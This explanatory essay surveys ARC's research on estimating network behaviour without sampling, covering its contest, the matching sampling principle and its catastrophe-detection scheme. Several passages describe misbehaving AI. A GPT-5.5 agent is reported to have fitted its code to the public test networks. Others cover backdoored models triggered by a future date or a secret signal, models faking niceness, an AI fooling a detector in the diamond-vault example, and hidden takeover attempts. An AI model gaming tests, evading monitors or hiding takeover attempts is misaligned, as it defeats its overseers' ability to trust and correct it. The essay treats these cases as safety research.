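ARC opened its contest for random networks so that others could improve on this algorithm. It runs the contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants submit a program that takes a network's weights and returns the average output of every neuron. The graders measure the program's squared error on the last layer against a very large sample. They then multiply this error by the share of the computing budget the program used, which is counted as at least one tenth, and AIcrowd ranks the lowest scores first. The graders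 count every arithmetic operation, so fast hardware gives no advantage.

Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but Hilton and colleagues wrote in their announcement that they strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The organisers changed the networks twice, as they set out in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026):

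| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Layers divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Budget, in runs of the network | about 65,000 | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Main prizes | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The best score earns $25,000 in Phase 1 and $50,000 in Phase 2. The entries that most improve understanding of such estimates earn a further $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. The Alignment Research Center prefers mechanistic ideas to heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable AI-written code, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026).

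### Phase 1: clever sampling wins

ARC's approach mostly lost on networks with 32 layers. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an entrant's survey compiled with the help of a language model, concludes that methods that propagate means and cumulants were no longer competitive. Its first version reports that the gain from ARC's third-order algorithm shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. One team that began with a calculation from the weights switched to sampling and improved its score 23-fold (*Variance reduction beats closure refinement*).

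The best samplers didn't choose their inputs at random. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles every output, so a program can account for the input's length exactly and only has to average over directions. Several teams used the same fixed set of 66,048 directions, spread so evenly that the expected error is about a third lower than with the same number of random directions in opposite pairs. The entrant kaileh57 proved that, for an idealised infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of that size, averaged with nonnegative weights, could do more than about 0.02% better.

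These entries use mathematics about networks in general, but they still get information about the particular network by running it. Some also use information derived from its weights. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes one sampling entry and one purely mechanistic entry. The sampling entry used a cumulant calculation through the ninth layer to correct its sampled averages, which reduced the error by 17.6%. The purely mechanistic entry had less than a quarter of the error of ARC's third-order algorithm in the team's own tests, but its score was about 18 times worse than the sampling entry's.

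The top of the public ranking is harder to interpret. Two entries had errors far below what any published method could explain, and they disappeared when the organisers recalculated the scores. The organisers had tested every entry on 50 public and 50 private networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the entrant marius_binner pointed to another submission whose computation was identical on every private network but varied on the public ones, which suggested that someone had fitted it to the public set. The entry that then took first place passed the recalculation, but its author has not published the method.

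### Phase 2: wider networks and a better result for deduction

AIcrowd acknowledged that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, and made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. The ratio of layers to width became 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks Wu and colleagues used for their main results. jamesrahenry had also found that plain sampling overtook a simple calculation from the weights before 24 layers at a width of 64, but needed at least 48 layers to do so at a width of 1,024.

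The change had a large effect. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a Phase 2 entry that ranked about tenth in September and uses third-order cumulant propagation without sampling. ARC's own version of that algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so much of the work went into making it more efficient. The table compares public scores with the score for plain sampling, using figures from jamesrahenry and 504aldo.

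| Phase | Entry | Method | Score compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Puffi, mechanistic | Cumulants | 2.6 times worse |
| 1 | Team Puffi, sampling | Fixed directions, corrected with cumulants | 7 times better |
| 1 | First place after the recalculation | Unpublished | 35 times better |
| 2 | ARC's example program | Means and covariances | 3 times better |
| 2 | 504aldo | Third-order cumulants and part of the fourth | about 220 times better |
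| 2 | First place on 10 September | Unpublished | about 440 times better |

One shortcut in 504aldo's program halved the error with almost no extra computation. A computationally heavy part of the fourth-order calculation turned out to be nearly proportional to the covariances, so the program replaces it with a single constant per layer, fitted on eight public networks. The estimate is computed from the weights, but its accuracy depends partly on this observed proportionality, which nobody has derived or explained. Another entrant looked for the same pattern in a different version of the fourth cumulants and found that it almost vanished in the deeper layers. 504aldo replied that the two had measured different objects.

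### Entries written by AI

The contest also tests how far AI can get on a problem with a clear numerical score. Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's estimator, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. They recorded 25 ideas that failed, with a measurement for each. In Phase 1, one entrant listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, and another reported editing no code by hand.

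AI systems also found ways to improve the score without improving the method. One entrant's GPT-5.5 agent fitted its program to the public test networks, and a second language model caught this. An 82-page report suggests that so many teams may have arrived at similar designs because they consulted similar models.

Similar entries can also be copies. 504aldo published the code during the contest, and a commenter soon counted 13 identical submissions under other names. Another entrant changed one constant, which made the matrix multiplications take less compute and improved the score by 3.5%. The number of cumulant entries high in the ranking is therefore poor evidence that many people found the approach independently.

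Submissions closed on 17 October, and one entrant expected the winners to be announced on 15 November, but neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have announced the winners of either phase by early December 2026. The Phase 2 leaders' methods are not public. In September their programs were more accurate than 504aldo's and used less compute. 504aldo guessed that they represent the cumulants in some entirely different way, or don't use them. The scores suggest that the leaders use some form of deduction from the weights. The best published sampler in Phase 1 beat plain sampling about sevenfold, and reaching the top score in Phase 2 would take a more than 400-fold improvement.

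## Trained networks: advice as large as the weights

Trained weights have structure that random weights don't, and an estimate that ignores this structure can be badly wrong. ARC hopes to capture the structure in the advice, π. ARC's matching sampling principle, published in November 2025, sets out how accurate the resulting estimates should be. Nobody has proved the principle, and ARC doesn't yet have a general way to produce the advice.

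### The principle in symbols

M<sub>θ</sub> denotes a network with design M and weights θ. Averaging its output over N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC writes ε² for 1/N, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs.

In ARC's first version of the principle, every design M has an estimating program G, and every choice of weights θ has some advice π whose size is at most proportional to the size of θ. For every ε, the program then meets three conditions:

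- **Time:** G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- **Error:** (G(θ, π, ε) − average of M<sub>θ</sub>)² ≤ ε² × variance of M<sub>θ</sub>
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

One program has to work for every network of the same design, and the same advice has to work whether the program has time for ten runs or ten billion.

The third condition excludes programs that only sample. Suppose the advice contains only a rough argument that the average output is 0, and the program runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling program would estimate the average as about 1. ARC thinks a mechanistic program should return 100/2<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of input bits, because the advice gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist,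 and the program may return 1 only if the advice contains that explanation.

### How advice could keep up with sampling

ARC argues that a program that doesn't generalise from examples can still do as well as one that does. Its argument uses a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple calculation predicts that the circuit outputs 1 for 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. With so many possible inputs, the difference is too large to be due to chance, so the circuit must have some structure that the calculation didn't account for.

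One possibility is that several gates share an input, and the advice can include this fact. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 for about 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then consists of the fact that only these ten bits matter. It doesn't include a reason for the 49%, because that figure is due to chance. The program finds it by running the circuit on all 1,024 combinations.

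If the program is limited to 512 runs, it can check half the combinations and count the rest as 50%. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. The advantage is small because the circuit's behaviour on those ten bits is effectively random. This is why ARC only claims in its principle that a program can match sampling. ARC expects a program that matches sampling for all possible weights to do much better than sampling on trained networks, whose behaviour has more structure.

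### Keeping the answer out of the advice

The first version has a loophole because the advice could be the average output itself, such as 0.4217, which the program could copy. This would be short, fast and exactly right, but would explain nothing.

ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, c, called the context. For a language model, c might be the first half of a prompt and x the second half. The program has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and the error condition becomes:

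average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x of M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)

The advice can't depend on the context c. It could still list the answer for every context, but *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that the table would be too long if there are many contexts. A 100-bit context has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible values. A ten-bit context has only 1,024, and a table of that size might fit in the advice, so this restriction works only for long contexts.

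The program has to be accurate on average, not for every context, because a context could itself be a complicated program that the network runs, and the advice would contain nothing about that program. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi (2025), *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, Paul Christiano adds that someone who chooses a very specific question may also have to supply extra advice roughly as long as the question.

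The principle covers much more than neural networks. For example, M could be a machine that runs any program θ for up to a million steps. A single estimator for this machine would solve the problem for every network design, because any network can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than its weights.

### Why the size of the weights should be enough

ARC limits the length of the advice because it wants to update the advice at every step of training, which is practical only if the advice isn't much larger than the weights.

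It also has a philosophical reason to think that this much space is enough. If an object had far more independent structure than it had room for, ARC argues, that would be an "outrageous coincidence". A rough count shows why. Suppose a network's weights take up 1,000 bits, so there are 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible networks. Now suppose one of them has 2,000 unrelated patterns, each of which half of all networks would have by chance. The expected number of networks with all 2,000 patterns is

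2<sup>1,000</sup> × 2<sup>−2,000</sup> = 2<sup>−1,000</sup>

So no such network should exist. But this count works only for patterns that someone could have named in advance, because a search through a finished network will always find accidental ones. ARC has no formal rule for distinguishing accidental patterns from those that could have been named in advance. In June 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer wrote that ARC had neither a complete list of the types of structure nor a good way to encode them.

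Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, describes a possible counterexample from mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's team could not find a simple argument for it, even an informal one. Matolcsi concludes that ARC has to believe the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

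### Building the advice during training

Advice is only useful if someone can find it, so ARC also states a "train and explain" version of the principle. A training program T turns a random seed s into weights. An explaining program E uses the same seed to produce the advice, and may take at most about as long as T. The error limit then applies on average over contexts and seeds. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining together take twice as long as training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

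The original principle is the special case in which both programs have unlimited time. T can then search for the worst possible weights, and E can find the most helpful advice for them.

As Winer describes it, whenever training adds something to the network, E adds the same thing to the advice. This could be a fact about the world, such as that a chemical improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer, or a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in Go. He thinks extracting all of this from a finished network would be completely infeasible, because it could be as hard to find in the weights as the workings of a scrambled program are in its code.

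E therefore has to run from the start of training. Developers often continue training an old model, and then there would be no advice for the earlier training. Matolcsi thought this could make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

### A trained layer on top of a random one

In 2025, ARC made progress on one small case, a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights leading into that layer are random, and gradient descent trains only the weights leading out. Cumulant propagation can fail here because it drops the high-order cumulants that training may make important.

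ARC's researchers instead approximate the output before the last activation function by a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of degree d fill a table with d dimensions. With ten inputs, the tables for degrees 1, 2 and 3 hold 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers. With these tables, the program can in principle calculate the cumulants it needs, and from them the average output.

The advice supplies the tables. ARC found that they fit within the size limit if 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden neurons, and it believes E can learn them while training runs. But each cumulant is a sum of infinitely many products of these tables. Brute force can approximate the sum only if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For other networks, the program needs a method for finding the products that matter, and ARC had only part of that method. It also didn't know whether the finished method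 would be faster than sampling in practice.

There has also been progress on a problem with no random weights. In December 2026, Hilton and colleagues reported a mechanistic estimator for the output covariances of a chain of linear operations. It beats sampling even when an opponent chooses the operations. However, the chain has no ReLUs, which cause most of the difficulty in a neural network.

### Compressed weights as advice

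ARC's most general idea for the advice is a compressed version of the weights. Any structure that could make an estimator inaccurate should also make the weights easier to describe. ARC would first look for an estimator that works without advice when the weights can't be compressed. For other networks, the advice would be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the weights. The estimator would check that the program rebuilds them correctly, then analyse the program instead.

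The word "quickly" is essential, as Winer shows with AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce all its weights, so AlphaZero has a very short description by the measure used in formal versions of the irreducibility objection. But using that description means repeating all of the training, so it doesn't help an estimator with little time. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

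The Alignment Research Center doesn't think the idea quite works as stated, because of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a network first puts its weights through such a function, and everything it does afterwards depends on the results. The results could have an obvious pattern even though the weights look random. The advice would then need to compress the results, so a general method has to work out what to compress as well as how.

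### Advice that nobody can check

If the advice is a compressed copy of the weights, the estimator can at least check it by rebuilding the weights and comparing them with the originals. The matching sampling principle doesn't require the advice to be checkable in this way, so the advice may contain claims that the estimator cannot check.

ARC allows the advice to be as large as the weights, partly because it wants its guarantee to cover the whole training procedure and partly because some true claims cannot be checked quickly. Its example of such a claim involves a random oracle, an imaginary function whose outputs are independent coin tosses, with a fresh set of tosses for each choice of weights.

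Say the weights take up 1,000 bits and there are 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) inputs. For nearly every choice of weights, the share of 1s is within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%. But there are 2<sup>1,000</sup> choices, and in the most extreme of them the share is about 1.8 points away from 50%. Suppose someone picks those weights and the share of 1s is 51.8%. Nothing in the structure of the function explains the extra 1.8 points, so the advice can only be an assertion that the share for these weights is unusually far from 50%, and by how much.

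An estimator that ignored this claim would count every unchecked input as 50%. Its error would stay close to 1.8 points until it had checked a large share of the million inputs, whereas sampling gets its typical error down to 1.8 points in about 750 runs. The cautious estimator therefore needs roughly 1,000 times as long, and the weights have 1,000 bits. This is no accident, because the number of bits determines how extreme the worst choice can be. If advice had to be checkable, ARC would therefore raise the time limit to

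(|θ|/ε²) × time(M<sub>θ</sub>)

where |θ| is the size of the weights. With a billion weights, an estimate that took an hour would take more than 100,000 years.

A machine can use ARC's explanations but can't generally check them, so the phrase "machine-checkable" doesn't fit. Unlike someone with a solver certificate, a regulator who receives a network with ARC's advice needs evidence that the developer ran the right explaining program during the real training. Someone with the seed and the training data could in principle repeat the training and the explaining, but that would take as much computation as doing them the first time. Comparing the estimates with sampled runs takes much less computation and would expose errors about common behaviour, but not about rare events.

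People could still check the method itself if ARC proved that a particular explaining program and estimator meet the error limit for a given way of training. The guarantee would hold only on average over many training runs, so a single network could be an exception.

### The plan in 2026

Winer describes the whole plan as a pipeline that starts with a program that monitors training, detects structure as it forms and turns it into advice. An estimator uses the advice and a description of the inputs the network will receive to calculate a quantity that matters for safety, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers then train the network to lower that estimate. The table shows how far Winer thought ARC had got with each part by June 2026.

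| What the plan needs | Progress |
|---|---|
| Estimators for many kinds of computation | Several often far outperform sampling |
| A way to detect structure and turn it into advice | No non-trivial case fully understood |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Very little work, but the questions are now well defined |
| A mathematical definition of good behaviour | The most neglected part |
| Optionally, a way to tell whether outputs look good for the right reasons | Mostly on hold, with no precise conjecture |

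The second row matters most for trained networks. Winer writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

The ban on sampling is harder to apply to real-world inputs, because nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC would allow sampling to learn about the inputs but not about the network. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean, the program can estimate the mean from examples and then calculate the network's average output from the weights. Winer argues that training may have selected weights that make the network look better than it is, whereas natural data hasn't been selected to mislead anyone. He makes an exception for data that someone has deliberately tampered with.

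### Two bets and a one in ten chance

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians discovered thousands of patterns by hand and could reliably explain them the same way. Gradient descent now discovers far more complicated behaviour, and Christiano hopes it can also find the explanations.

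The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already called finding explanations the likely main technical risk, since there was no simple reason to think it would be feasible. The 432-weight AlgZoo network is discouraging evidence, because gradient descent found its weights and ARC's researchers still can't explain them. But they worked largely by hand, and the bet is about an automatic search that nobody has built yet.

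Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

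Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Given those odds, a one in ten chance may be a better reason to run an organisation than it seems.

### Matolcsi's obstacles

Matolcsi left the Alignment Research Center (ARC) because he had come to doubt that its plan could work. ARC recommends his three posts about the obstacles to its own readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. He puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at about 0%, and says that people at ARC usually said 10–20%. He admits that his figure may sound overconfident. He also writes that, with so much at stake, any higher number would have obliged him to keep working there, so the figure isn't purely a forecast.

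His greatest worry is what he calls empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in its weights explains those events. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to include this regularity as a brute fact. But if explanations may include any regularity this way, one could also include that a model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to. A model that only pretends to be nice would then pass without further explanation.

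Christiano replied in 2026 that an explanation may include brute (unexplained) facts only about the data. ARC used to think it might also have to leave some facts about computation unexplained, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, but it now expects to explain all of them. Among facts about the data, it prefers simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights. The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating the claim requires describing the model.

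Matolcsi's second worry is that the search for explanations could focus on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't connected the two. A search that rewards deep explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never reach the part of the model that is planning to deceive someone. An early commenter replied that ordinary training involves similar choices and somehow works well. Matolcsi wasn't convinced, because training only has to learn what improves performance, whereas ARC's search must also expose deception, even when explaining it doesn't improve performance.

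Christiano now thinks that explaining a model's computation doesn't require such choices. For a model with a trillion parameters, he hopes for a single π of about the same size that covers all the learned structure and helps with any typical question. The advice leaves out unstructured details. The estimator computes these as needed, and gets more of them right the longer it runs.

Some choices remain in how to explain models that use the internet or a Python interpreter, because the explanation also has to include facts about those tools. ARC would train a separate model of the outside world, which it hopes would learn roughly the same facts as the AI. Christiano expects this to be easier than explaining the network, but ARC hasn't tested this approach.

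These replies make the plan clearer but also more demanding, as Christiano acknowledges. ARC can no longer dismiss an awkward behaviour as a brute fact if it arises from computation alone. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the details. In his original post, he wrote that he would change his mind if a single method explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks.

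## A chess player and a catastrophe detector: what would be certified

Suppose ARC's plan worked and a trained network came with accurate advice. People couldn't read the advice, so its value would depend on which questions an estimator could use it to answer. In the summer of 2026, a commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked what a successful explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano's replies describe concretely what ARC hopes to be able to say about a network.

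### A chess program that isn't trying

The reader had in mind programs such as Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, which use neural networks and play far better than any person. Christiano expects such a network to be about as hard to explain as a language model. Given a good explanation, an estimator should predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, with less computation than it would take to play the games. The estimator also needs an explanation of the opponent, because the result depends on both players.

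The explanation should also help with other questions that would be easy for someone who understood the program. An estimator could find positions that the program handles badly by identifying the assumptions the program's play relies on and breaking them. Given the rules of chess, it could estimate how often the program would attempt an illegal move. It could not teach anyone the rules, because it doesn't use human concepts.

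If the program sometimes decides not to play well, its estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to more wins. But Christiano says the word "trying" would never appear in any output of the system. A program that was weak in endgames would also get a lower estimate, so telling the two cases apart would take further questions, such as whether the estimate changes with who is watching.

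Christiano applies the same idea to an AI that tries to take over. People could ask the estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The probability should jump when the AI starts its attempt, unless the AI can hide it from any investigation. People could then ask about a more drastic investigation, in which they first shut down every AI system. Christiano thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, but calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

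### A model, a detector and a distribution

In its November 2025 post, ARC describes a simple scheme for preventing catastrophes. It has three parts:

- **M**, the AI model, turns an input x into an output.
- **C**, the catastrophe detector, returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. It could be a group of language models that investigate the output at length.
- **D** is the distribution from which the inputs come.

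The average of C(M(x)) over inputs from D is the probability that the detector reports a catastrophe. Developers would search for distributions that make this probability high while training M to make it low. They couldn't run C on every output once M is in use, because C might take much longer to run than M.

Developers already use adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train the model on them. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model for which this search could fail. The model behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspaper articles dated 2032, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit.

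With a good estimator, the testers wouldn't need to find an article that convinces the model. They could fill in the president's name and other details at random, so that some combination would probably convince it. The estimator might then find three neurons that each check one detail and cause the bad behaviour when all three are active. It could account for that possibility even if nobody knew which input would activate all three. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also presents methods that don't rely on running the network on particular inputs.

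A calculation from ARC shows how much this could save. Suppose C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>

Sampling would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to find one catastrophe, whereas ARC says about three million runs are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. That is optimistic, because with a million runs for each condition, there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never occurs, which would make the final estimate zero. With 100 million runs for each, the typical error would be about 17%, and sampling would still need over three billion times as many runs.

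### What the number depends on

The calculation is badly wrong if the conditions aren't independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a secret signal that makes all three conditions hold. Catastrophes would then be a billion times more common than the estimate, but each condition would become only 0.1% more common, too small a change to detect in 100 million runs. An AI that waits for a signal before acting could behave this way. Counting how often each condition occurs therefore can't show that the conditions are independent, so the estimate needs evidence of this from the structure of M, C and D.

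The estimate also applies only to the distribution D. ARC's formal statements use random bits as inputs, but a generative model could turn those bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals. The estimate would then cover the pictures this model generates, which may differ from the photographs people upload.

Some inputs are hard to include in any distribution. ARC's example is a model that behaves catastrophically if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. ARC wants to be able to remove this behaviour without factoring the number, so the scheme has to allow distributions that nobody can sample from. Hilton suggests describing such distributions indirectly. Here the description could be "inputs containing two numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048".

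Finally, the scheme depends on the detector, C. If M is more capable than C, it may find catastrophic outputs that C classifies as safe. The estimate of how often C returns 1 could then be exactly right but a poor measure of how dangerous M is. Training M to lower the estimate could even teach it to produce such outputs.

### Safe for the usual reason

ARC hopes to handle a fooled detector with mechanistic anomaly detection. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes this as detecting strange things happening in a network, in the hope that they warn of a treacherous turn. A treacherous turn is when an AI that has been behaving well turns against people.

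ARC compares the problem to an AI that guards a diamond in a vault with cameras. The cameras normally show the diamond because it is there. If the AI put a photograph of the diamond in front of each camera, the pictures would look the same for a different reason. ARC's plan has four steps:

1. Make C good enough that M can fool it only by deliberately working out how.
2. Build an explanation of why C usually returns 0 on the training inputs.
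3. Use it to build an anomaly detector, A, which returns 1 when C returns 0 for an unusual reason.
4. Train M to minimise the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, which is 1 whenever either detector returns 1.

M then scores well only if its outputs look safe for the usual reason. But an unusual reason isn't always a bad one. M might produce a harmless answer in an unfamiliar way when a question is in a language missing from the training data. And if M was already fooling C during training, fooling C could be part of the usual reason.

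In his overview for ARC, Winer wrote that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, and reward hacking, where it exploits flaws in how they score it. But he couldn't "even begin to articulate" how it would work, and didn't think anyone else at ARC could explain it. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic that it was possible.

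### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests estimation methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. The methods estimate the probability that a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token, such as "tree", which serves as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. The inputs are eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words.

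For each kind of text, they tested up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost always find no cases at all. They compared four methods:

- **Independent-token importance sampling** makes tokens that favour the target more common in the input, then corrects for the change. If an input is now 1,000 times as likely as before, it counts as a thousandth of a case.
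- **Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling** changes one input token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination.
- **Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD)** records the network's internal activity just before the last step and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,000 records into more than four billion combinations.
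- **Gaussian logit difference** fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table gives the average losses, where the best constant guess represents plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
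|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

All four methods beat plain sampling, but the two that search for suitable inputs did best. On the four-layer model, Metropolis–Hastings reduced the loss by 44% and QLD by 18%. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, it improved but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling. They attribute this to QLD's assumption that the two parts are independent.

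Importance sampling has a different weakness, which is that it has to find inputs that produce the rare output. Suppose a model outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives that output a probability of 2<sup>−256</sup>. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is also essentially adversarial training, so Wu and Hilton remain more interested in methods that use the network's internal activity.

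Before scoring the methods, they adjusted each one's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. They did this partly because an estimate of zero would have an infinite loss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero, so it didn't need this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned exactly zero, while QLD's estimates tended to be too high.

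Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance together have a one-in-a-billion chance. The method samples patterns of internal activity instead of text, so it may count patterns that no text could produce. It did at least as well as QLD when the loss treated overestimates and underestimates alike, but QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

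A single token is also far simpler than a real catastrophe, which might involve a long conversation or a model that runs its own Python code. Hilton agreed with a questioner that ARC would have to handle all of this, and said it sounded "scarily ambitious". Angell, Singhal and colleagues study complete answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt by sampling from a version altered to be unsafe and correcting for the change. This takes far fewer samples than running the original model. ARC's cumulant method can estimate rare events without sampling, but so far only in random networks.

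### What the weights leave out

Even a perfect estimate of how often C returns 1 is of little use if C detects the wrong thing. Another reader of *Returning to ARC* argued that the weights can't determine what C should detect, because alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, their intentions and their situation. Following an instruction to the letter may be helpful in one situation and negligent in another. Judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted requires knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken and who else was affected. The reader accepted that explanations could support narrower claims, such as that a system never takes an irreversible action without confirmation.

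Wu and Hilton show how to make a vague event precise. To define "the model writes buggy code", they suggest asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and counting the event as having occurred if the answer ends in "YES". The resulting probability is well defined, but it is the probability that GPT-4's answer ends in "YES", whether or not the code has a bug.

Christiano discussed the problem of meaning with another reader, saying that ARC currently works on facts about computations, which have exact definitions, and will later move on to things people can observe, which are still straightforward to define. Hidden facts, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault, are harder to define. ARC hopes to define the diamond's presence as the cause of certain regularities in what people observe, but Christiano said this idea was far from complete. The reader replied that someone would still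 have to check whether a mechanism labelled "diamond" responds to diamonds, to pictures of them or to the habits of the people who labelled the data.

Winer prefers an AI that follows the user's current preferences on most matters and defers to the user's future judgement on hard questions. The AI must improve the world, as measured by that judgement, without manipulating it. Winer doesn't expect ARC to be able to test such techniques for years.

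Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" raise a similar dispute. In 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether an AI meets the specification in that model. Critics doubt that anyone can define harm, or model the world, well enough for such a proof to mean much outside the model. Supporters reply that many useful tasks are narrow enough to specify, and that the world model can include uncertainty. A proof that an AI meets its specification is stronger evidence than an estimate, but people still have to choose the specification.

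### Every input or an average

A certificate for a chess network might establish that it never chooses an illegal move from any position in a given set. A single exception would show that the certificate or its checker was faulty. Someone might instead estimate that the network chooses an illegal move once in a million positions drawn from a given distribution. Neither one illegal move nor a short run of legal ones would contradict that estimate.

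ARC's proposed guarantee covers only the average squared error over contexts and training runs, but it still limits how often a single network's estimate can be far off. At most one training run in 100 can have a squared error at least 100 times the average, which means an error at least ten times the typical size.

For very rare events, the matching sampling principle guarantees almost nothing. If an event has a small probability p, its variance is also about p, so an estimator with time for N runs may have an error of up to

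√(p/N)

With p = 10<sup>−18</sup> and N = three million runs, the error limit is about 6 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. An estimate of zero would meet it, and so would one 500,000 times too high. A program that always output zero would meet the limit for any event rarer than about one in N. The catastrophe scheme therefore relies on ARC's expectation that, on trained networks, estimators will do far better than the principle requires.

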